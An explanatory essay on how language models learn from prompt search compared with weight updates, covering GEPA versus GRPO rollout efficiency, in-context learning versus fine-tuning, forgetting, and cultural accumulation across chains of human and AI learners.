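Prompt search, unlike most note-taking, keeps only the instructions that raise a measured score, so researchers can compare it directly with gradient descent on the same model and tasks. "Faster" could mean fewer rollouts, less money or less elapsed time, and the faster method by any of these measures might still end with the lower score.

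Two 2023 systems, OPRO and Promptbreeder, established the idea of having a language model write prompts. OPRO showed a model earlier prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. Promptbreeder kept a population of prompts and had a model mutate both the prompts and the instructions for mutating them. Both systems selected prompts by score. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) also lets the model read an account of what went wrong. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) report in *GEPA* that the method beat a standard form of reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer rollouts.

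### How GEPA revises a prompt

One of the systems they tested answers questions that need several Wikipedia articles. It searches once, summarises what it finds, and then writes a second search query. The original prompt for the second query only tells the model to write a query from the question and the summary. GEPA improves this prompt as follows.

1. It starts a pool containing only the original system and scores that system on 300 validation examples.
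2. It picks a system from the pool and one of that system's prompts to revise.
3. It runs the system on three training examples and records the queries, the reasoning and some written feedback, which for this task lists the relevant documents the system still hasn't found.
4. A language model reads the record and rewrites the prompt, adding any specialised facts and any general strategy that worked.
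5. GEPA runs the revised system on the same three examples and discards it if the average score hasn't improved.
6. If the score has improved, GEPA runs the new system on all the validation examples and adds it to the pool.
7. When the rollout budget runs out, GEPA returns the system with the best average validation score.

The prompt it found for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, says that the first search often covers only one of the things the question involves, so the second should look for what is missing. For example, if the summary describes a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, the second query should target the region.

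Three examples are too few to show reliably whether a new prompt is better. If the old and new prompts both succeed half the time, the new one will score higher on three examples about a third of the time, by luck. GEPA therefore needs the larger validation set, which uses most of its rollouts.

GEPA chooses which prompt to revise by comparing results on individual validation examples rather than by average score. Suppose prompt A succeeds on the first and second examples, B only on the third, and C only on the first. GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every example, but keeps B because only B succeeds on the third. It then chooses between A and B at random, with A twice as likely because it is best on two examples. When the researchers made GEPA always revise the prompt with the best average, the search kept trying to improve one early success, and the final score of Qwen3-8B,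 an open model with 8 billion weights, fell from 61.3 to 54.9 across four tasks.

An optional step, similar to genetic recombination, merges two systems that have improved different prompts. Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average from 67.0 to 68.7 but lowered Qwen3-8B's from 61.3 to 57.6. Agrawal and colleagues blame the drop on the timing of the merges and the share of the budget used for them, which the team hadn't adjusted for the smaller model.

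### Scoring attempts against their group

The reinforcement-learning method in the comparison was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and GRPO scores each attempt against the others. In the form given by *GRACE* (2025), attempt i gets an "advantage" of

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

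where rᵢ is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are for the whole group. Gradient descent then makes every token in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A cap limits how much any one update can gain from changing a token's probability.

When the reward is pass or fail, the advantage depends only on q, the share of the group that passed. *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) gives it as √((1 − q)/q) for a pass and −√(q/(1 − q)) for a failure. If 3 of 12 attempts pass, each pass gets about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one passes, it gets +3.32, so rare successes count for more. If all 12 fail, the system can't learn from the group because the rewards are identical. When each attempt has a 10% chance of passing, all 12 fail in about 28% of groups.

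*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) keeps GRPO's groups of attempts but replaces the numerical advantage with written lessons. The model compares the attempts in a group and writes down what made some better than others. These lessons go into the context for later attempts, and the weights don't change. Suppose 3 of 12 attempts to repair the web service start Redis and pass the tests. Ordinary GRPO makes everything in those three attempts more likely, including any irrelevant edits. In the training-free version, the model can write that Redis must be running, provided it identifies the right difference.

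### How much one attempt can teach

A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is easy to predict. If the chance of passing is p, the average is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A pass/fail result provides at most 1 bit per attempt when half the attempts pass, 0.47 bits when 10% pass, and 0.08 bits when 1% pass. At a 10% pass rate, 24,000 attempts provide at most about 11,000 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, drawing on Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, gives a similar figure of roughly one bit per episode for GRPO and related methods.

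A written error report can carry much more. If the coding agent's tests could be failing for any of 32 equally likely reasons, and the report identifies the right one, the agent learns 5 bits from one attempt. At a 10% pass rate, it would need at least 11 pass-or-fail results to learn as much. The report might run to thousands of bits, but most of them would be timestamps and file paths irrelevant to the repair.

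Some of the relevant information is also useless for later tasks. Naming one missing article out of a million takes about 20 bits, but the same article probably won't answer the next question. Facts about a programming toolkit are more likely to carry over, because a function that doesn't exist in one task won't exist in the next. In a test of this kind, GPT-4o had to write code for a new type of chip. GEPA's prompt, which included warnings about unsupported functions, raised GPT-4o's score from 4.25% to 26.85%.

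Prompt search can also produce prompts full of details from particular tasks instead of general lessons. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) ran GEPA on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first phase and 195 after the second, and most of the added text was lessons from individual tasks. Some of the text seemed to be hardcoded from the first phase, and the prompt transferred badly. GPT-5.5 wrote the revisions, so a weak model probably wasn't the cause.

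This failure can be avoided. *P^2O* (2026) uses GEPA to write prompts for mathematics problems that are hard for a model, and keeps a revision only if it also helps on 300 separate hard problems. The revising model typically received feedback on fewer than 300 of the 1,980 problems, so memorised answers couldn't explain improvement on the rest.

Two other works discuss how much text feedback should help. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write prompts and reports that it reached a stable result in under half the steps when it could read critiques of earlier failures. The paper attributes this to the extra information in the critiques, but it assumes that advantage instead of measuring it. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the opposite puzzle of why reinforcement learning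 works with so little feedback. It may get one score for hundreds of thousands of tokens, while pretraining gets a correction at every token.

One plausible explanation is that a pretrained model already has most of the skills it needs. If it could approach a task in 1,000 ways, identifying the best one would take only about 10 bits. Reinforcement learning can therefore still produce a useful result, although its low information rate makes it slow.

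### Rollouts and scores

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA and GRPO on Qwen3-8B, using several benchmarks. HotpotQA has questions that require several documents to answer. HoVer tests whether a system finds all the documents needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, a system gets help from an outside model while trying not to reveal the user's personal information. GRPO trained for 500 steps, each with 12 attempts at four tasks, for a total of 24,000 rollouts.

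| Task | Untrained score | GRPO score | GEPA score | GEPA rollouts | GRPO rollouts per GEPA rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,438 | 3.7 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 678 | 35 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 6,858 | 3.5 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,157 | 11 |
| Average | 48.9 | 51.1 | 61.3 | | |

The 35-fold reduction in rollouts comes from IFBench, where GEPA gained less than two points and GRPO made the model slightly worse. With 294 test questions, the three-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. On HotpotQA and HoVer, where GEPA's lead was large, it used a little over a quarter as many rollouts as GRPO.

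GEPA's average lead on these four tasks is 10 points, the figure given in the paper's first version. The current version adds two sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO did better on one of them, AIME 2025. Counting AIME as a fifth task would reduce the average lead to about 8 points, even if GRPO's win there was tiny. The abstract gives GEPA's largest lead as 20%, but the HotpotQA scores differ by 19 points, which matches the conference version of *GEPA*.

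The rollout counts are unfair to both methods. GEPA's count includes validation, and only 737 of its 6,438 rollouts on HotpotQA were on training examples, whereas GRPO's 24,000 are all training rollouts and exclude validation. But GRPO's count includes the whole run, even though it may have reached its best score well before the end. GEPA needed between 306 and 1,179 rollouts, depending on the task, to match GRPO's best validation score.

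GRPO may also have been a weak baseline, since 24,000 rollouts raised its HotpotQA score by only one point. The researchers tried several settings by hand and used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. LoRA probably wasn't the problem, because Hugging Face's estimate implies that reinforcement learning needs little capacity, and GEPA had a similar lead over GRPO when the researchers trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer.

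The training budget is a more serious concern. Agrawal and colleagues cite projects that used up to hundreds of thousands of rollouts. They also write that gradients accumulated for 20 steps before each update. If they mean whole training steps, the weights changed only 25 times.

The evidence therefore supports the claim that GEPA learns more per rollout than GRPO, at least when rollouts are limited and written feedback is available. It doesn't show which method would score higher with more training. GRPO might have kept improving after 24,000 rollouts, and its win on AIME shows that it can sometimes beat a good prompt even within that limit.

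Prompt search also helps more on some tasks than others, and *p1* (2026) finds that its effectiveness depends on how the rewards vary. If one prompt succeeds 20% of the time and another 80%, four attempts with each will often show which is better. Distinguishing a 50% success rate from 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 800 attempts with each. Prompt search is therefore quick when wording matters a lot, but when wording hardly matters, it can waste most of its attempts on random differences between prompts.

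### The prompt or the feedback?

GEPA and GRPO differ in the feedback they get as well as in where they store what they learn. On HotpotQA, GEPA's revising model could read which documents were missing, while GRPO received only a score. More detailed feedback should speed up learning wherever the lessons are stored, just as a student who gets comments on every essay should improve faster than one who gets only marks.

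Gradient descent can use written feedback too. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduces Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model attempts a task and receives feedback such as an error message. With that feedback in its context, the model would predict different tokens. SDPO trains the weights to make those predictions without the feedback, so one error message provides a correction at every token. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) similarly trains a model's first attempts on the better answers it gives after reading feedback.

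The table sorts the methods by what they change and what they learn from.

| What changes | Scores only | Written feedback as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | OPRO, Promptbreeder, MIPROv2 | GEPA |
| Weights | GRPO | SDPO |

MIPROv2, a 2024 method that searches over instructions and worked examples without written feedback, gives a rough idea of how much that feedback matters. With Qwen3-8B, it averaged 55.1 on the four tasks, compared with 51.1 for GRPO and 61.3 for GEPA. Changing prompts without feedback beat changing weights by 4 points, and GEPA added another 6. These gaps don't isolate the effects of changing prompts and adding feedback, because MIPROv2 also puts worked examples in the prompt and GEPA searches differently.

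The SDPO results suggest that learning through text doesn't always take fewer trials than updating weights. On hard questions with only pass-or-fail rewards, SDPO updated the weights while working on a single question. It was as likely to find a solution as a model that kept its earlier attempts in a continuing conversation, with a third as many attempts. A conversation is a much weaker way of learning from text than GEPA's tested prompts, so this result doesn't show that SDPO would beat prompt search. A fairer comparison would give GEPA and SDPO the same error messages and the same number of rollouts.

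### Money and elapsed time

Prompt search can be cheap. GEPA's experiments with GPT-4.1 mini cost $86 in total. There is no comparable figure for GRPO, because its runs used Qwen3-8B on graphics processors the researchers chose. GEPA probably cost less than GRPO on Qwen3-8B, since it used fewer rollouts and didn't need training hardware, but the number of rollouts saved doesn't directly give the amount of money saved. Using a model to write the prompt revisions also costs money, although GEPA needed only 17 to 90 revisions per task on Qwen3-8B.

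A longer prompt also costs more every time the system runs. If GEPA adds 1,000 tokens to a prompt and the system runs a million times, the model reads a billion extra tokens. At an assumed price of 40 cents per million tokens, that comes to $400, several times what the search cost. Changing the weights adds no tokens, so it can become the cheaper option for a heavily used system. GEPA's prompts are cheaper to run than MIPROv2's because they are up to 9.2 times shorter.

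Elapsed time depends on how many rollouts can run at once. With enough hardware to run each batch in parallel, it depends on the number of sequential steps. GRPO had 500 training steps. On HotpotQA, GEPA ran its 737 training rollouts in batches of three, which makes about 246 steps. Adding 64 revisions and about 19 full validation runs brings the total to roughly 330. If every step took equally long, GEPA would be about 1.5 times faster, although it used 3.7 times fewer rollouts. On IFBench, it would be about 11 times faster with 35 times fewer rollouts. With little hardware, the speedup would be closer to the reduction in rollouts.

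GEPA's one-at-a-time search is partly a design choice. *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (2026) tested several revisions in parallel on LiveBench-Math and HoVer, which cut elapsed time by a factor of about three to four. Most of the parallel settings did at least as well as the original on new examples, and one reached a strong validation score with fewer evaluations and less money. This is good evidence that GEPA can run faster, but the tests didn't compare it with gradient descent. Gradient descent also benefits from more hardware, so these results don't show which method takes less time.

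### Changing the prompt and the weights together

Developers can combine prompt search with gradient descent. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (2025) describes an earlier project, BetterTogether, that first improved a system's prompts and then trained its weights on successful attempts. The combination beat either method alone. The 2025 paper follows the same order, optimizing the prompts with MIPROv2 and then training the weights with GRPO.

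A better prompt can make reinforcement learning more efficient by producing successes to learn from. If a model passes 2% of the time, about 78% of groups of 12 attempts will contain no successes and give GRPO no learning signal. If prompt search raises the pass rate to 20%, only about 7% of groups will have no successes. So when a system combines prompt search with gradient descent, some of the speed that appears to come from gradient descent is due to the prompt.

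*Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) alternates cycles of GEPA with stretches of reinforcement learning. Each GEPA cycle produces a set of prompts, and the model's attempts at a problem are divided among them. GRPO-style scoring can then reward an attempt for doing better than attempts that used other prompts. In most of the paper's experiments, each GEPA cycle was limited to 960 evaluations, and the next cycle started from the prompts the previous one had found.

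*WHALE* (2026) searches over a model's whole harness, meaning the code and instructions around it, not just its prompts. It first keeps the harness fixed and trains the weights on successful attempts. It then keeps the weights fixed, proposes and tests new harnesses, and uses the best one in the next round of training. Human culture and genes also influence each other, but genetic evolution can't respond to a new technique within days. In a system like WHALE, the weights learn more slowly than the harness but adapt to its latest improvement almost immediately.

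### Who writes the revisions?

GEPA depends on a model that can read a failed attempt, work out what caused it, and write a useful instruction, and the model gained that ability through gradient descent. The rollout counts leave out the text and computation used in pretraining, just as comparisons with human learners often leave out evolution. GRPO also starts from pretrained weights, but it doesn't have the model explain its failures, so it makes less use of what the model learned in pretraining.

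The comparison also leaves out pretraining. GEPA can beat a round of reinforcement learning at adapting an existing model, but nobody would expect it to turn random weights into a model that reads English. In terms of the analogy, the experiments compare two ways of teaching an existing learner, and they provide little evidence about whether the learner is faster than the whole process that built it.

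Better models may explain some of the recent progress in prompt search. Earlier work often found that worked examples helped more than rewritten instructions, but GEPA's instructions beat MIPROv2's combination of instructions and examples. Agrawal and colleagues attribute this mainly to newer models' ability to follow instructions and reflect on their own outputs, along with GEPA's design.

Developers can also train a model specifically to write prompts. *RLPE* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen-3.5-9B. One baseline is GEPA, which uses the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol to write revisions and, unlike the trained model, can test its prompts on validation examples. If training like this works well, gradient descent will keep improving prompt search, just as it can improve note-taking.

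## What can weight updates store that text cannot?

Prompt search and note-taking don't change a model's weights, so any lesson they produce has to work as text in the context window. Developers could train the same lesson into the weights instead, but the model might then use it quite differently.

### One lesson in two places

When the coding agent's note about Redis is in the context window, the model can look back at its exact words and combine them with anything else it has read. But the agent has to load the note in every session. If developers train the note into the weights, the agent no longer has to load it, and the lesson takes up no space in the window. The lesson might then also affect projects that don't use Redis, and it would be harder to delete than a line in a file.

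Fine-tuning can also store a fact in only one direction. Suppose the training text names a film director before her film. Gradient descent makes the film's title more likely after the director's name, but this doesn't directly make her name more likely after the title. The model may then fail to name the director when asked who made the film, which researchers call the reversal curse. If the sentence is in the context window, the model can usually answer questions in either direction.

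### Context against fine-tuning

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in context or through fine-tuning. They used made-up facts, many of them in nonsense words, so that the model couldn't rely on what it had learned in pretraining. It answered reversed questions about fictional celebrities almost perfectly when their descriptions were in context, but got almost none right after ordinary fine-tuning. With the material in context, it also did clearly better on syllogisms, such as inferring from "all troff are glon" and "all glon are yomp" that all troff are yomp.

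The gap was smaller when the facts supported one another. The researchers replaced the words in a hierarchy of 110 real categories of animals and objects with nonsense. Fine-tuning then produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts pointed to the same answers. When the material gave only a category's parent, such as the larger group an animal belongs to, the model struggled to infer the rest even with the material in context. For the largest datasets, the researchers put only an eighth of the documents in the context window, partly because longer contexts made the model perform worse.

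They also combined the two methods. A model read the material in context and wrote rephrasings, reversals and other inferences, which the researchers added to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often worked better than giving the model the material in context. So weights can store reversals, but only if the training text states them explicitly.

Weights have an advantage when a model must absorb a pattern from many examples. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) used artificial languages whose strings of symbols follow a hidden grammar. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 example strings, either in context or through fine-tuning, and checked whether each model assigned higher probabilities to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones.

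Fine-tuning generally did better than in-context learning when the new strings came from the same language as the examples, and the two methods tied when the strings came from a different one. The models performed similarly after fine-tuning, but their in-context learning varied widely and even depended on which symbols the language used. The largest model had 13 billion weights, so bigger models might do better in context.

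The amount of data matters too. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure what a model learns by how many bits it saves when predicting an answer. If the probability of the right answer rises from 1/8 to 1/2, the model has saved two bits. On average, the saving is

information stored about the answer + correction of the model's initial expectations − loss from imperfect use of what is stored.

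This applies to both context and weights. A long context may contain every relevant fact and still help little if the model uses it badly.

In one of their tests, models predicted air pressure on wing sections. With 128 example designs, a model whose weights were trained on the examples won every run against one that learned from them in context, but with 32, the in-context learner won two of three runs. The two were different models, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of where the lessons were stored. The result still fits the other evidence that text is good for using a few facts flexibly and weights are good for learning from many examples.

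### Could notes be enough?

*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026) argues that notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes in continual learning (learning while a system is in use). An agent would keep short memories in its context window and store detailed documentation on disk. These notes would supply the facts of a particular job, while gains in general intelligence would come from each new model.

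The essay's example is a model with a context window of 1 million tokens, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and each adds 1,000 tokens of memories, the other half fills up in 50 days. A new model then inherits and compresses those memories, and a longer window might help it last another 50 days.

The arithmetic is right, but the essay says the inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

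| Assumptions | Days until the notes fill their space |
| --- | --- |
| As in the essay | 50 |
| 1,000 tokens of memories a day | 500 |
| 800,000 tokens reserved for the task | 20 |
| Ten copies of the agent share one set of memories | 5 |
| A window of 2 million tokens, with 500,000 reserved | 150 |
| The agent also removes 2% of its notes each day | Never |

In the last row, the notes level off at 500,000 tokens because 2% of that is 10,000, so removals match additions. Inheritance can also limit the notes. If a new model arrives every 50 days and halves the notes it receives, they never exceed 1 million tokens. With 500,000 tokens reserved for work, a window of 1.5 million would be enough indefinitely.

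Space therefore looks manageable if the agent can tell which notes to remove, but the evidence on that is less encouraging. In the ARC-AGI experiment described earlier, most models' notes had stopped helping after 400 updates. An agent doing ten tasks a day would reach that point in 40 days, so its notes could become useless before they filled the context window.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* acknowledges that current models aren't very good at writing or using notes. To write a useful note, a model has to judge what a fresh session wouldn't already know. The essay predicts that developers will improve these skills with reinforcement learning, by scoring how well later sessions perform with the notes. Some of those sessions would involve unrelated tasks, so that the model learns when to ignore a note. The essay presents this as an untested sketch, and the trained note-takers described earlier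 kept their files for only one task.

### The missing linear algebra

Byrnes thinks notes fail when they contain too many new ideas that depend on one another. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts the model couldn't answer tricky questions that go beyond the books or make further progress in the subject.

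A language model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information can't travel from later layers back to earlier ones, so the number of layers limits how many ideas the model can build on top of one another. For example, understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices. If a model wasn't trained on these ideas and only has textbooks about them in its context, its weights still contain nothing about them when it starts on the next token. A student might need months with the same textbooks, but her brain would change as she studied, and she would begin to understand pages that had been gibberish.

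One commenter replied that the model can write its conclusions down. Its early layers can process what its later layers produced, so the number of layers no longer limits the whole chain of reasoning. The model might write an explanation of matrices in familiar terms, then use it to work on eigenvectors. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is just more textbook material, and the model still has only one pass through its layers to make sense of it before writing the next token.

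The commenter is right that writing removes the fixed limit on sequential steps, but each token still carries little information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token can carry at most about 17 bits from the model's last layer back to its first. A 500-token explanation carries at most about 8,300 bits, whereas a weight update can change billions of numbers. We can't tell from this whether a good explanation would fit in 8,300 bits, because that depends on how much relevant knowledge the model already has.

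The two also disagree about how much new understanding AI systems would need. The commenter accepted that current models would fail the linear algebra test, but thought that AI research might still make plenty of progress using concepts that models already have. Byrnes is thinking of inventing whole new fields, but a system that could never invent linear algebra might still automate a lot of research.

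### A model from 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights trained on English text from before 1931, although some later material got past the filters. Some people who doubt that context is enough use Talkie in a thought experiment. They expect that training it on modern data would produce useful scientific ideas much more easily than giving it a 10-million-token context window full of modern science.

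Levine and colleagues tried a smaller version of the in-context approach. They gave several Python functions to models trained on pre-1931 text and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each problem. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Talkie, for example, turned a function for encoding a message into one for decoding it by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

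Training on code got further. *talkie-1930-coder* (2026), a version of Talkie fine-tuned on 100,000 records of agents doing software engineering, solved about 20 of 446 real software problems (4.48%). Featherless AI's *talkie-web-coder*, which has the same architecture but learned from web text before its coding training, solved 5.75%. Given the reported uncertainties, that difference could be due to chance. Both scores are low, but they suggest that weight updates made up for much of what Talkie had missed in its original training.

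This comparison between context and weights isn't fair, because the in-context models saw only a few functions and took a different test. A fair one would be hard to run, because even if each coding record were only 1,000 tokens long, the full set would fill a million-token window a hundred times. Talkie is also small, and a much larger model with the same gap in its knowledge might learn far more from a textbook.

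### Training notes into the weights

If text is better for some lessons and weights for others, an agent could first write a lesson down as text, and developers could later train it into the weights. This is called consolidation, by analogy with how human brains turn recent memories into lasting ones.

Training a model on a text often isn't enough for it to answer questions about that text. In *PASTA* (2026), a model correctly answered 2% of questions about news articles from after its training data ended. Seven rounds of plain fine-tuning raised this only to 26%. Questions and answers written from the articles helped more than augmented versions of the text, and the standard version of the method used 50 pairs for each passage. This agrees with what Lampinen and colleagues found about reversals. A model can use a fact stored in its weights when its training has covered the different ways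 it might need to use that fact.

The new training data also has to be better than what the model would produce on its own. A model learns nothing on average from training on a large, unfiltered sample of its own writing, because the sample contains each piece of text about as often as the model already predicts. Consolidation can add information if the model first answers with its notes in context and is then trained to give the same answers without them. SDPO does much the same with error messages. Consolidation can also keep only the answers that pass a test. Either way, a mistake in a note can end up in the weights, where it is harder to find.

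Byrnes doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts and train them into their own weights. One commenter thought the success of a recent mathematics system made such a setup more likely to work, though the system probably hadn't come up with new concepts itself. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean to check its proofs, unlike human mathematicians through most of history.

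### How new lessons damage old ones

The main obstacle to consolidation is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new ruins an earlier ability. A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

and both weights start at zero. The first task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), and gradient descent solves it by setting the weights to (1, 0). The second task is to output 0 for the input (1, 1). Gradient descent changes both weights equally, because both inputs are 1, and stops at (0.5, −0.5). This solves the second task, but the network now outputs 0.5 on the first.

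The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks, and training on the two together would find them. *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2025) points out that larger networks usually have enough capacity too, since a network that forgets when it learns two tasks in sequence can typically do well on both when it learns them together.

Developers can therefore reduce forgetting by mixing old examples with the new ones, though this takes more computation and requires keeping suitable old data. Some evidence suggests that models can absorb recent knowledge without being retrained from scratch. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) continued pretraining six models on text from after their cutoffs. OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 1B gained the most, while gains in the Llama family were limited. According to its subtitle, the study updated knowledge "without catastrophic forgetting", but adding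 recent facts is an easier test than years of learning on the job.

Another approach is to leave the original weights alone and store new lessons in a small set of added ones. In the debate over Byrnes's post, one commenter pointed to Doc-to-LoRA, a method from Sakana AI in which a second network generates such weights almost instantly. But each customer might need a separate set, and developers might have to regenerate every set for each new model. *Prosaic Continual Learning* gives this as a reason to prefer notes, which a new model can simply read.

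Notes also remain useful for facts that change quickly. *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that training each new model on records of earlier work improves its general knowledge of the world but not its knowledge of its current situation. A later model might be better at repairing web services and still need a note that this project stopped using Redis yesterday.

### The Baldwin effect

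Evolution has something like consolidation. In the Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896, learned behaviour guides later genetic change. Suppose some birds learn to open a new kind of seed and survive because of it. Selection then favours birds that learn the trick faster, and their descendants may eventually need little or no learning. Learning affects the population's genes only by changing which variants are useful.

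In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987), Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan simulated this with organisms that had 20 possible brain connections. Each connection had a gene that made it present, absent or learnable. Only one of the roughly 1 million possible arrangements was useful, and getting 19 connections right was no better than getting none. Without learning, selection had nothing to favour until an organism happened to be born with all 20 right.

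The simulation had 1,000 organisms. On average, half of their genes were learnable, a quarter were right and a quarter were wrong. Each organism made up to 1,000 random guesses at its learnable connections and stopped if it found the solution. Its fitness was

1 + 19n/1000,

where n was the number of guesses it had left. An organism that never succeeded had a fitness of 1.

If an organism has ten learnable genes, the chance that its ten fixed genes are all correct is one in 1,024. When they are, it has about a 62% chance of finding the solution, and its average fitness is about 8. With one more gene correctly fixed, it finds the solution sooner, and average fitness rises to about 12. Learning therefore lets selection favor partial progress toward the solution. In the simulation, wrong settings almost disappeared and correct ones spread, but many genes stayed learnable. Going from five learnable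 genes to four raises the calculated average fitness only from 19.4 to 19.7, so selection only weakly favors fixing more genes.

By the same reasoning, training a note's lesson into the weights is most worthwhile when an agent needs it often and would otherwise spend a lot of effort on it. The note about Redis takes up a few tokens and might be out of date next month, so there is little point in training it in.

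The comparison fails when it comes to how a lesson moves into the slower store, which is genes in evolution and weights in AI. In evolution, genes that happen to produce the learned behavior have to arise, and selection can take many generations to spread them. Developers can train a model directly on the agent's notes. That is closer to the discredited idea that parents genetically pass on what they learned, except that in AI it can work. Selecting models for how quickly they learn, without copying any of their lessons, would be closer to the Baldwin effect.

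Hinton and Nowlan's simulation also leaves out forgetting. Setting one gene correctly there never changes another, whereas gradient descent changes weights that the network also uses for other things. Consolidation can therefore be much faster than the Baldwin effect and still damage the network's other abilities, a problem the simulated organisms never had.

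## Do AI systems build on one another's notes across generations?

To repeat the human pattern, AI agents would have to remember their own lessons and improve on what other agents leave them.

Cumulative culture requires later agents to do better than earlier ones because of what they inherited. They must also do better than a single agent given the same total number of attempts, because otherwise one learner could have achieved as much by carrying on. Suppose the coding agent works through ten sessions, each leaving notes for the next. If the notes make the tenth session go better than the first, the first condition is met. The second is met only if the tenth session also goes better than the tenth session of an agent that remembers the previous nine in full.

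The second condition is stricter than the one human culture had to meet. People die, so a chain of people can know more than any one person, even if someone who lived for a thousand years would have learned more from the same experience. But an AI agent can keep working at least until its context window is full, so developers can choose between one long-lived agent and a chain.

### Generations of small learners

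Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, expressed the second condition as an inequality:

score of generation G after T steps > score of one learner after G × T steps

If each generation gets 1,000 steps, the fifth must beat a lone learner that has had 5,000.

Their agents were small networks trained by reinforcement learning, and they learned by watching a predecessor act instead of reading. One task was to work out a hidden sequence of digits, and another was to visit goals in the right order on a small grid while seeing only nine squares at a time. The weights stayed fixed during these tests. Each new agent watched the best agent of the previous generation, less and less often, until it had to act alone. On both tasks, later generations beat a lone learner with as much experience. On a third task, finding short routes between cities, the lone learner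 meant to have equal experience barely learned in training, so this task did not properly test the second condition.

In another version, every generation started from random weights and trained alongside its predecessor. On the digit task, learners did better after one round of inheritance than a single learner trained for the length of five generations. Cook and colleagues think the single learner settled too early on a mediocre strategy. Resetting part of its network also helped, so some of the benefit of generations came from starting afresh.

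These small agents come close to meeting both conditions, but the inequality covers only one line of agents. Each generation had several agents, and the researchers let the next generation see only the best one, so the whole population may have used much more experience than the lone learner. The agents also accumulated less when the demonstrator they trained with was too accurate, apparently because they came to rely on copying it. Rogers's snerdwumps had a similar problem when too many copied.

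### Players with two lives

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) studied people who left written advice for one another. They put 80 people into ten chains of eight and gave everyone the same ten simple video games. In one, the player had to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. In another, the player pushed boxes into holes. The instructions explained little more than which keys to press.

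Each player had two lives per game and then wrote a message for the next player, who could read it before and during play. Players could edit the message they had received instead of starting a new one. They also earned a bonus that depended partly on how well the next player did.

The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before. Later players also needed fewer key presses per level. Every player had the same two lives, so the improvement probably came from the messages, and the chains meet the first condition.

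The messages grew from a median of two sentences to six. Players who did well edited them more, which helped protect good advice from bad players. A player might fail the first level of a game that the previous player had completed, but the next player could still complete the game because most of the advice had survived.

To test the second condition, Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who had played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average individual reached the same highest level after about the same number of lives. The chains therefore don't meet the second condition, but their performance is impressive because each player started with only a few sentences from the previous player.

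The comparison is rough because the lone players came from an earlier data set, with different recruitment and pay. They also restarted from the last level they had reached, while each new player in a chain had to begin at the first. The chains might have done slightly better than the lone players if they hadn't had to start over.

### Chains of language models

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, adapted this experiment for language models. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds, each with hidden rules that can be explained in 300 characters. One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials are right and the agent has already made one other move. An agent that takes too long loses its life without being told why. The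 starting position changes from life to life, so memorising a sequence of moves doesn't help.

In the chain, eight agents play one life each, and each gets only a 300-character note from the agent before. The alternative is a single agent that plays eight lives in one conversation and keeps its whole history. Each life is scored from 0 to 5, and the table shows the chain's and the single agent's average scores over lives five to eight.

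| Model | No information | Chain of notes | One agent | Told the rules | Lives one agent needed to match the eighth generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 4.1 |
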